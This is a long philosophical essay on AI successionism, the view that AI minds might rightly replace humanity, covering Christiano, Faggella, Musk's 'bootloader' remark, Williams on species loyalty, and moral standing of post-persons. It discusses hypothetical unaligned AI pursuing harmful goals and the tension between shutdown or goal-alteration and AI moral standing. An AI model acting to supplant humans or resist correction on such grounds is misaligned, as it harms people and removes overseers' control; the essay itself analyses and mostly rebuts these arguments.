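Conscious successors could still fill the universe with something worthless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts and that losing one of them could ruin the future. For example, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever. An AI with goals chosen at random would be much further from human values. The usual illustration is a "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

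*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this illustration has made people too pessimistic about unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't try to do what people want. The essay relies partly on a Twitter poll, which can show why people hold a view but not whether it is right. Still, current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their goals are hardly random.

Lavazza and Vilaça go further and suggest that even a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might be a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. Erler thinks this is unlikely for an AI that people built purely as a tool. If they told it to cure cancer, for example, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

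Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, separates the question of whether an AI deserves good treatment from the question of whether it would do anything good with the universe. Sympathetic people tend to confuse the two, but a conscious AI could deserve kindness and still have terrible plans. Christiano thinks that people who trust AI to turn out well are comparing it to a child, and that comparing it to a corporation would be just as accurate. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy maximizing some strange version of profit.

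He does believe that some unaligned minds would be good successors. He imagines running evolution again inside a computer until it produces a civilization, then giving that civilization control of the real world. Its members would never have learned human values, but they would have developed much as humans did, and it would be odd if the worth of their future depended on details such as the size of their planet. Nobody can build AI this way at present, so the thought experiment supports only the possibility of good unaligned successors.

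Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must produce at least 90% as much value as an aligned AI. In 2018 he guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI might recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by building it, though he said more thought could take the figure down to zero or above 90%. By that guess, an average unaligned AI would fall far short of his standard. Another reason he preferred aligned AI was that it would leave people free to think longer and change their minds.

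### Going extinct and being extinct

How bad it would be to lose humanity depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes between *going extinct*, the process by which people die out, and *being extinct*, the lasting state that follows. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, only the process can be bad, because of the suffering it causes and the lives it cuts short. On this view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children. Torres accepts the view, with some qualifications. On a "further-loss" view, the lasting state is also bad because the world would lose, for example, the happiness of later generations or the only beings who could enjoy its art and finish its science.

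An AI that killed eight billion people would do something terrible on either view, but the views differ on Shiller's peaceful version. Someone who holds the equivalence view has no reason to object to it, but may have no reason to want it either. On this view, nobody loses anything by never existing, so being extinct isn't bad. By the same reasoning, artificial minds wouldn't gain anything by coming into existence.

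Further-loss views can support replacement, which is awkward for people who hold them out of a desire to protect humanity. If extinction would be a disaster mainly because of the happiness it prevents, happier successors could more than make up for it. People who object to losing human songs, jokes and family celebrations can reject this conclusion, because the successors might have no interest in any of them.

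### Torches and bootloaders

Other successionists argue from humanity's role in the universe. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. For Faggella, the successor must be conscious and must keep developing and discovering new kinds of value, which humans may be unable to imagine.

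In September 2025 Faggella organized an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. He told them that consciousness is a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

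The torch image doesn't support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. Faggella's criteria are stricter than those of some people who came to hear him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AI has learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But a library preserves human text too, and we wouldn't say that humanity lived on in a library without readers.

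Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, looks to thermodynamics for guidance. He argues that matter tends to organize itself to capture and dissipate more energy, and that people should help this process along. But people have no duty to start forest fires, which also dissipate a great deal of energy.

Elon Musk describes humanity as a *bootloader*, the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over to it. In a post from October 5, 2026, reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, also recalls him saying that carbon-based life may be just the bootloader for silicon-based life. Many readers took the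 October post to mean that machines should replace people. Musk didn't say that, but the comparison encourages this reading because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the operating system is running.

A bootloader has a purpose because a programmer wrote it to start the computer, but nobody designed humans to start superintelligence. Biologists do speak of purposes without a designer. When they say that the heart is for pumping blood, they mean that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their purpose, since it doesn't explain why animals have them. Humans exist because their ancestors survived and had children, so even if they go on to produce superintelligence, that won't be the reason they exist. Similarly, bacteria added oxygen to the air about 2.4 billion years ago, which later made large animals possible, but that isn't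 why those bacteria existed.

Even a real purpose wouldn't settle what people should do. A couple might have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, but she can still become a dentist.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism's appeal. Most people who make AI more capable have heard the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism resolves this conflict by letting them see the end of the human era as progress and themselves as its heroes. It also eases the sadness of expecting machines to surpass everything people are proud of. Kulveit notes that people more commonly resolve the conflict by believing that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first.

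This may well be true, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. A woman who has just bought an expensive house has a motive to believe that the neighbourhood is safe, and it may be safe, but her friends should check the crime figures instead of taking her word for it. Similarly, outsiders shouldn't treat the popularity of successionism at AI companies as much evidence in its favour.

One commenter objects that Kulveit should have answered his opponents' arguments before explaining their psychology, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Shiller makes the opposite charge, that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own existence. Even if all these explanations are correct, they don't show whether the world would be better or worse without humans.

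Kulveit does give separate reasons for rejecting successionism. He says its supporters often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treat this as support for whatever kind is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Shiller's paper, for example, considers minds carefully designed to have excellent lives, and a change that nobody forces on anyone. A race between companies to build the most capable AI is unlikely to produce either.

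### What would removing humans add?

Even if the successors are everything Shiller hopes for, they may have little to gain from humanity's extinction. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose the successors spread through space and humans keep one billionth of the available resources. That could be enough for people to live well, since it is about twice the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Suppose also that all the resources would support a billion units of value in the successors' minds.

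The successors could then support one unit with the human share. Even if human lives were worth nothing, removing humans would raise the total only from 999,999,999 units to a billion, or by about a billionth. If human lives have some value, the increase is smaller.

The successors might not be conscious, but a 10% chance of that wouldn't stop someone who simply added up the value from removing humans. It isn't quite fair to weigh that 10% against a gain of a billionth, because the humans' share of the value is tiny too. Say that humans get half a unit of value out of their resources, and conscious successors would get a whole unit. Removing humans then gains half a unit if the successors are conscious and loses half a unit if they aren't. Weighted by their chances, the gain is 0.45 units and the loss is 0.05.

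The answer changes if surviving humans could correct the mistake. Suppose that, if the successors feel nothing, humans have a one-in-a-million chance of finding out and giving the resources to minds that do feel. Keeping humans is then worth 10% of a millionth of a billion units, or 100 units, which is more than two hundred times the possible gain from removing them. The same reasoning applies if the successors are conscious but have worthless goals.

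The impartial argument may therefore support creating better minds, but it gives very little reason to get rid of humans in the process. An essay from the research organization Forethought suggests a similar division, in which present human values would govern nearby space and distant regions would produce as much value as possible. Shiller's small human communities would also fit this arrangement.

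Replacing humans could raise total value by a larger proportion while the successors are still confined to the Earth than it would later. If people were using half of the resources and the successors could create far more value with them, removing humans could nearly double the total. The impartial case for replacement is therefore strongest at the start, when people know least about the minds they have made.

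Coexistence would also have to be fair to the artificial minds. To keep AI safe, developers test it, confine it, alter its goals and shut it down, all of which could wrong a being with moral standing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI that deserves moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to treat it well without letting it become a threat. Balistreri argues that designing minds to enjoy serving people wouldn't solve the problem, because a slave made to like slavery is still a slave. He would rather have artificial people grow up gradually and learn their values as children do. If that can't work, he thinks people should prevent machines from becoming persons at all.

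The calculation also doesn't protect humans in every case. If people became certain that the successors were conscious and had good goals, there would be no mistake left for humans to correct, and the total would be slightly higher without humans. Even a slight difference could amount to a great many lives. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> simulated human lives, and a billionth of that is 10<sup>49</sup>. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong to remove humans needs a reason that doesn't depend on the total, such as a right to go on living or a special concern for one's own kind.

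## May humans prefer their own kind?

In July 2015, Elon Musk and Larry Page, then running Google, argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in California. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tell the story in *Ego, fear and money* after speaking to two guests. Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

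In April 2026 Musk told a court that OpenAI exists because of this insult, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Accounts differ on the date of the quarrel. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party.

*Speciesism* is bias in favour of one's own species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He starts from the principle that equal interests deserve equal weight. If a burn would hurt a dog as much as a child, the dog's pain matters as much as the child's. In his view, someone who gives it less weight merely because the dog isn't human makes the same mistake as a racist who discounts the pain of another race. Singer still allows people to treat animals and humans differently because of what they can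 do or feel. For example, he thinks it is usually worse to kill a person than a mouse because a person has plans for the future.

By that definition, Musk's fear wasn't speciesist. He was afraid that machines would kill people. That would violate Singer's principle too, since a machine that ignored human interests because they weren't digital would have the same bias in reverse. Page would also have to show that digital life-forms have interests. But many people would side with humanity even against machines with rich inner lives, and Singer's argument does apply to those people.

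### Williams on the human prejudice

Bernard Williams defended siding with humanity in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains Williams's argument and answers its critics.

In Williams's view, humans matter a great deal from the human point of view, and this is all that people need when they give humans special consideration. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important or unimportant. Religious writers used to hold that humans had a special place in the scheme of things, and many people now reply that humans are an insignificant speck. Williams thinks both make the mistake of assuming that such a point of view exists.

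Williams adds that people treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason to act. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent the victims are. Singer would look for a different reason, such as the victims' ability to suffer or to plan their lives. Williams calls this kind of view "personism" and asks why those abilities should count. If they count because humans care about them, then being human counts too, since humans also care about that. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, he thinks personists are imagining that the universe favors their view.

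Williams also attacks the "impartial observer", an imaginary person some philosophers use as a model of fair judgment. He says that an observer who really took on all the world's suffering would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take on everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts that this would console anyone who was also feeling every torture. But people can be impartial without sharing everyone's feelings, as a nurse in an emergency department is when ranking patients by need.

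A philosopher's course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise a more serious problem for Williams's argument. People who think humans are *not* more important than other animals also judge from a human point of view, and they needn't appeal to the universe either. Williams therefore removes one objection to preferring humans but doesn't show that people should prefer them.

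### Wiser aliens

Williams tests his view with a story about well-meaning aliens who are wiser and fairer than humans. They conclude that the world would be better if humans lost their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities, and they can bring this about painlessly. In a harsher version, they conclude that the world would be better without humans, and Williams then asks, "Which side are you on?"

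Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), which quotes the question, suggests that truly moral aliens probably wouldn't put anyone in this position and would instead adopt a rule against interfering with less developed civilizations, like the "prime directive" in science fiction. But people with good intentions have often interfered. Many of the Australian officials who took Aboriginal children from their families believed they were helping the children.

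Williams suspects that a consistent personist would have to join the aliens. If only reason, fairness and suffering count, and the aliens understand all three better than people do, then a human who resists seems to give in to the bias that personists condemn. Williams himself would resist out of loyalty to his species. He compares this to a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. He knows that lies and violence often accompany such loyalty. Still, although he finds "many things to loathe about human beings", their sense of identity as a species isn't one of them.

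### Is species loyalty like racism?

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009). Williams had pointed out that racists usually either give no reason for discriminating or invent one, for example about intelligence, whereas people openly treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Savulescu answers that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could give "he's white" as his only reason, and people who favour humans could make up a bad excuse, such as that humans have souls. Savulescu is right that the difference proves little, since a racist who offers no excuse is no better than one who does. Williams himself accepted that it doesn't show the human preference to be innocent.

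Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that biology can't be what they value. Grau replies that they would still think of their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. This is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his view less useful as a reason to favour humans over AI. If a silicon neighbour can be human in the sense that matters, some artificial minds might be too, and loyalty to humanity would then include them.

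Savulescu thinks few people would make the same effort to rescue the humans in the burning building if all of them were permanently unconscious, so being human can't have been the whole reason for the rescue. Yet being human does seem to count for something. Grau mentions Cora Diamond's observation that people don't eat their dead, although a corpse can't think or suffer.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu examine how much a preference for fellow humans may count. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the mental capacities of a person, they think he must save the alien. If the human is conscious and has those capacities too, they think the rescuer may choose the human. They suggest this is because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals.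 They consider this a weak reason, which applies only after the rescuer has met his stricter duties to the alien.

A shared history can't be enough, though. Suppose both people in the fire are human, and a white rescuer picks the white stranger because he is white. The rescuer could also appeal to a shared history, but his choice would still be ugly. Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher John Cottingham's proposal to accept only loyalties that people need in order to flourish, which would allow family loyalty but not racism. They object that the proposal would make racism acceptable if it ever did help people flourish.

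The difference may lie partly in how people have used each kind of loyalty. White people used racial loyalty to enslave and exclude others, so a preference for white strangers continues an old injustice, even in a fire rescue. Humans have never oppressed aliens, but if they owned aliens and made them work without pay, saving the human first would look much more like racism. Companies do own AI systems, and if some of those systems turn out to have moral standing, people should be especially suspicious of species loyalty when it protects that ownership.

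### Three claims about siding with humanity

People who say that they side with humanity may mean quite different things:

- Humans matter more than other beings.
- Humans may favour humans, even if other beings matter just as much.
- Humans may refuse to be replaced, even if their replacements would matter more.

People can favour their own kind without believing that it matters more. A father who saves his daughter before a stranger's child needn't think that she is worth more, and he would expect the stranger to save their own child first. In the same way, if humans may favour humans, aliens may favour aliens. But if humans really mattered more, aliens would have to accept it too, and an alien firefighter would have to save a human before another alien.

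The right to refuse doesn't depend on rank or affection. A brilliant surgeon who needs a kidney can't take one by force from an ordinary man, even if she would do far more good with it. He can refuse without claiming that his life is worth more than hers, and even people who don't care about him can see that he has the right to refuse.

This weakens Williams's challenge. A personist may believe that every person has a right not to be killed, or have their mind altered, against their will. She can then resist the aliens without any special loyalty to humans, and members of a third species could join her for the same reason. But people who judge actions only by adding up good and bad outcomes may have to help the aliens. Singer accepts this. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find removing humanity to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but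 says that if this happened, people should reject their tribal instincts.

Savulescu suggests that humans could resist out of self-interest, like a soldier who deserts although he has a duty to fight. This comparison concedes too much, because it implies that humans who resist are failing in a duty. A man who keeps his kidney instead of donating it also acts out of self-interest, but he isn't failing in any duty.

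However, a right to refuse doesn't rule out every kind of replacement. The peaceful extinction Shiller describes wouldn't be forced on anyone, so people who object to it need another reason for wanting humans to continue.

### Preferring family, and keeping what exists

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, offers such a reason in her essay "Why I am not a successionist". She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilize or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She therefore claims that humans may favour humans, without claiming that humans matter more.

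Her example also draws on the right to refuse. Killing a stranger's family to make room for a better one would be wrong too, so the horror doesn't come only from love of one's relatives. By contrast, most people think a couple may have a baby even if they could instead spend the money helping another couple raise a happier one. This comparison with family suggests that people may go on having human children even if artificial minds would be happier. But parents aren't allowed to stop their neighbours from having children, so the comparison doesn't show that humans may prevent other minds from existing.

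Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. That explains the preference but doesn't justify it, since the urge to hurt a rival may be hardwired too. A better defence is that most people would still want to love their families after thinking about it, whereas many would gladly lose the urge to hurt rivals.

She would accept very gradual improvement in humans if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, and she compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps. For contrast, she imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks the chimps have no reason to be pleased, though the llamas may be better than the chimps were.

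The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed a reason to keep humans that doesn't depend entirely on kinship. He defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid. Suppose builders could put up a grander pyramid, but only by destroying the old one and building on its site. Many people would want to keep the old one, including people with no connection to Egypt. An alien could think humanity worth keeping for the same reason. Cohen thought humans also have a reason of their own, "that they are us".

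Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss. Savulescu also suspects that the attitude may be just a bias toward whatever happens to exist. But people may not have to choose between humans and their successors, because space has plenty of room for both.

### Scheffler on the people who come later

Samuel Scheffler gives living people a different reason to care whether humanity continues. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that their own lives will be no shorter, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that most of them would be deeply dismayed, and that many things they now do would seem less worth doing.

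Those readers may be dismayed because their friends and children would die prematurely in the disaster. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Everyone alive gets a full life, but nobody is born afterwards. He still expects widespread apathy and despair. Since most people manage to live with knowing that they and everyone they love will die, he concludes that in some ways the future existence of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

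This is partly a guess about psychology, and some things would keep their value. A good dinner or an evening with friends doesn't need later generations. But a lot of work does, and it matters who those generations are. A mathematician could leave an unsolved problem to an AI, which might solve it sooner than her students would. A doctor looking for a malaria vaccine needs future people who could catch malaria. Someone who teaches Welsh to children wants people to go on living and joking in Welsh, and an AI that speaks it perfectly might not satisfy him. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a reason to want successors who can carry on what living people value, and in many cases only humans could do so. It doesn't establish that humans deserve loyalty simply for being human, and Pugh and colleagues note that Scheffler is sceptical of that idea.

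### Are AIs humanity's children?

If AIs are family too, preferring one's own kind is no reason to object to them. Moravec called them "mind children". The economist Robin Hanson also regards them as descendants of humanity and thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. He argues that even without AI, humanity's biological descendants would eventually become very different from people today, who would dislike their values.

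Whether AIs are descendants depends on what makes someone a descendant:

- **Genes.** AIs have none. But adopted children have none of their adoptive parents' genes beyond what people generally share, and they are still family. Genetic links to particular ancestors also fade quickly. Someone gets on average only 1/1,024 of her DNA from an ancestor ten generations back.
- **Culture.** AI models learn an enormous amount of it from human writing. But conquerors can learn a culture as well. The Romans admired and copied Greek art and philosophy, and the Greeks whom they enslaved after destroying Corinth in 146 BC had no reason to think of them as their children.
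- **Upbringing.** A company trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and then rewards it for the kinds of answers the company wants. This shapes its behaviour, as parents shape a child's. But parents are supposed to raise a child for the child's own sake, and they don't sell access to it.
- **Shared values.** A son who rejects everything his parents believe is still their son, and a stranger who agrees with them isn't. Shared values don't make someone a descendant, though they may make people more willing to leave the world to him.

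A model trained on human writing inherits a lot of human culture and has something like an upbringing. Its values are harder to know, because human writing contains both sermons on mercy and defences of torture, and a model that has learned from both can write either. The values it acts on depend on the rest of its training.

There is some truth in calling AIs humanity's children, but the comparison gives little support to replacing humans with them. Hanson is right that biological descendants may have values that people today would hate, but that is a reason to worry about those descendants too, not a reason to trust AI. And if AIs are humanity's children, so are the human babies of the next century. Parents who adopt a gifted child don't ask their other children to leave, and a child who expects to inherit the house is not allowed to hasten the parents' deaths.

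### Surveys and experiments on human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people judge human extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad. They asked other participants to compare three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The study then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the second difference finds extinction *uniquely* bad, because it ends humanity's future as well as killing people.

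Some participants saw one of four changed versions. In one, zebras replaced people, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and a fourth added that surviving humans would have a very long and happy future. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
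|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the victims and forget the lost future. The sterility version is closest to a peaceful replacement because nobody dies. It doubled the share among British participants, but the increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

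More recent surveys give similar results. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad. About two-thirds of Americans in two samples, and 70% of a Chinese sample, said it would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants found strongest included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which fits Scheffler's view that people care about what comes after them. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless. But when 251 Americans ranked eight problems for society to work on, preventing extinction came sixth, behind law and order.

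None of these questions mentioned AI successors, so the answers can't show how many people would accept them. In the version with a very good future, participants were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which successors might preserve. Someone who dislikes extinction mainly because of that loss might mind replacement less, but someone who feels as Panickssery does would mind it just as much.

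The evidence about how people see artificial minds is better. In a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, although 38% supported legal rights for such AI if it existed. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which participants treated robots differently from humans even when the robots were perfectly human-like. Participants thought the robots lacked consciousness and a soul because they weren't biological. The bias persisted when the robots did purely mechanical work and when the researchers reminded participants of the robots' superior abilities, such as better memory.

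These results count against Williams's claim that people simply treat being human as a reason. The participants justified the difference by what they thought robots lacked, including a soul, which was the excuse Savulescu had imagined. Doubting that a robot is conscious is more reasonable, since some scientific theories also tie consciousness to physical structure. But if people would doubt it whatever the evidence, their doubt would be an excuse too, much like the racist's made-up claims about intelligence.

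## Could a more intelligent being have higher moral standing than a human?

People who rank humans above mice usually point out that humans can reason, plan their lives and judge their own conduct, while mice can barely do these things or can't do them at all. But if these capacities put humans above mice, a being with far greater capacities would seem to rank above humans. Most philosophers nevertheless hold that nothing ranks higher than a human, and they often describe human standing as "full". In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) compares this to a full fuel gauge, which can't go any higher.

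Philosophers call a being a *person* if it has the capacities, usually rational ones, that they think give ordinary adults their moral standing. A *post-person* would have higher standing than a person. A posthuman needn't be a post-person, because a being could be far more capable than any human and still have the same standing.

### Thresholds and scales

On a *scalar account*, moral standing rises with the amount of the relevant capacity. On a *threshold account*, every being above a certain level has the same standing. To see the difference, suppose someone could measure the capacity, and a mouse scored 1, a human 100 and a far more capable mind 10,000.

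| Account | Mouse (1) | Human (100) | More capable mind (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A hundredth of a human's standing | 100 times the mouse's | 100 times the human's |
| One threshold, at 50 | Less than a person's | Full | Full, the same as the human's |
| Two thresholds, at 50 and 5,000 | Less than a person's | A person's | A post-person's |

The scalar row assumes that standing rises in exact proportion to the score, though it doesn't have to. Someone who can save either the more capable mind or fifty humans should save the mind if standing is proportional, but the humans if standing depends on a single threshold.

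The accounts also disagree about ordinary people. If a woman has an IQ of 95 and her neighbour has an IQ of 105, the neighbour has slightly higher standing on a scalar account, but the two are equals on a threshold account. This equality is the main attraction of threshold accounts, since hardly anyone thinks that firefighters should rescue clever people first. Philosophers can combine the two accounts, so that an elephant counts for more than a lizard but all persons count the same.

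### Buchanan's single threshold

Allen Buchanan defends a single threshold for moral standing in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He takes from Kant the idea that persons are beings who can give one another reasons and hold one another to account. On his view, their standing depends on having this ability, and having more of it makes no difference. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares this to a driving licence, which gives a beginner the same rights on the road as an expert.

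On Buchanan's view, making a person much better at reasoning would produce "an enhanced person", not a being with higher moral standing. He also asks what could give a being higher standing. It's hard to see why someone who could read the whole *Oxford English Dictionary* in a few minutes should have a stronger claim to be saved from a fire. Buchanan accepts that people may lack the imagination to describe higher standing, but he is unconvinced that it could exist until someone says what it would depend on.

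Persons are also supposed to be *inviolable*, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one of them for the greater benefit of others. If persons already have this protection, it's unclear what more a post-person could have.

### DeGrazia's more reliable moral agents

David DeGrazia, a philosopher who works on animal ethics, tried to describe what Buchanan found hard to imagine. In his example, genetic enhancement has produced a separate population by 2145. Its members learn ten or more languages and notice their own biases with little effort. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under pressure as at leisure. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder.

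DeGrazia compares how these enhanced beings would see humans with how humans see dogs. He thinks a trained dog is slightly accountable for what it does, since it comes when its owner calls and doesn't bite visitors. People still rank the dog well below themselves because its accountability is so slight. The enhanced beings could say the same of humans, who are much less reliable than they are. DeGrazia concludes that the enhanced beings would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above humans as humans have for ranking themselves above animals.

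He leans toward giving up ranks, so that every being that can feel has the same standing. People could still treat beings differently according to what each has at stake. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four, the dog should go overboard because any of the people would lose more by dying. But equal standing wouldn't necessarily protect humans from more capable minds. If a human shared the lifeboat with beings who each had a thousand happy years ahead, the human should go overboard by the same reasoning.

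Buchanan replied that even the cleverest dog isn't accountable at all. An owner can train a dog not to bite, but can't ask it to justify a bite. The beings of 2145 would be more admirable than humans, but in his view that wouldn't give them higher standing, much as a saint has no stronger right to life than a shoplifter. He also argued that if every improvement in accountability raises standing, there are countless ranks, and ordinary people occupy different ones. If only a large improvement raises it, DeGrazia has to say how large.

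Buchanan has the better argument about dogs. A dog that drops a stolen sausage when someone shouts is reacting to the shout, and nothing suggests that it sees a reason not to steal. But his dilemma also applies to his own threshold, because children learn to give and respond to reasons gradually, and he can't say exactly when they cross it. He accepts that the threshold's lower edge is fuzzy, so he can't fairly demand a precise edge from DeGrazia.

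### McMahan on disability and sacrifice

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Jeff McMahan approaches the question by discussing humans who are conscious but were born without the potential for cognitive capacities higher than those of the most intelligent animals. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody suggests killing one of these humans for their organs, even to save several people. McMahan thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how both beliefs can be right.

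If standing rises with cognitive capacity, humans whose capacities match a chimpanzee's rank alongside it. A scalar account therefore threatens human equality far more seriously than the small difference between the two neighbours suggested. A threshold gives the neighbours equal standing, but doesn't secure it for someone whose capacities fall below the threshold.

Post-persons could strengthen the case for human equality. If people decide that a vastly more capable being need not outrank them, they accept that a huge difference in capacity needn't affect moral standing. That supports treating people with severe cognitive disabilities as equals too. But anyone who decides that the being would rank higher because of its greater capacities will find it harder to explain why such differences don't matter among humans.

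McMahan also challenges the claim that persons are already as inviolable as anything could be. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the killing of enough others. Suppose they agree that about a thousand is enough. McMahan finds it plausible that it would be permissible to kill one human to save only 900 post-persons, but to kill one post-person only to save perhaps 2,000 humans. Post-persons would then be more inviolable than persons, though persons would still be highly inviolable.

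Neiders objects that exceptions in emergencies don't show that inviolability comes in degrees. He is right that the same exception could apply to everyone. But McMahan needs only the possibility that some beings may be sacrificed only in a bigger emergency than others, and the exceptions allow for that.

McMahan's figures imply only a small gap in moral standing between post-persons and humans. If 900 post-persons count for as much as 1,000 humans, each post-person counts for about 1.1 humans. On his other figure, each counts for two. Most people think the gap between a human and a mouse is far larger, so a being could have higher moral standing than humans without exceeding them by as much as humans exceed mice.

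McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing the capacities people already have wouldn't raise their moral standing. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as animals' simpler capacities improved, and further improvement might produce another new capacity. He suggests, for example, the ability to experience another being's feelings directly while still reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Buchanan could reply that this is only a better kind of empathy, so a being who had it would be an enhanced person.

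The other suggestion is a strong form of free will, in which earlier causes don't determine a person's choices. Many people believe that this raises humans above animals, but many philosophers doubt that humans have it. If post-persons had it and humans didn't, post-persons would have a clear claim to a higher rank, but humans would also lack what was supposed to put them above animals.

### Agar on why humans can't picture higher standing

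Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013) that post-persons could exist, though he thinks creating them would be wrong. He borrows a distinction between two kinds of threshold from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in capacity raises moral standing. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but large ones may. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, but only a large improvement moves a student up to the advanced class. Similarly, ordinary adults could all have the same moral standing even if a higher one is possible.

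Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what higher standing would depend on, and Agar replies that people should expect this. If standing depends on a way of thinking, nobody can fully understand what it depends on without being able to think that way. Someone who fully understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic, can work through the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper. In the same way, a human who fully understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, however slowly, and would already be a post-person.

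This clever reply only removes an objection. As Agar admits, people would be just as unable to describe higher standing if it didn't exist. People can also often describe an ability they don't have. A chess fan can explain that a grandmaster sees a winning combination ten moves ahead, and why that matters in chess, without being able to find the combination himself. Buchanan wanted to know why a new ability would matter morally, and it isn't obvious that only those who had it could explain this.

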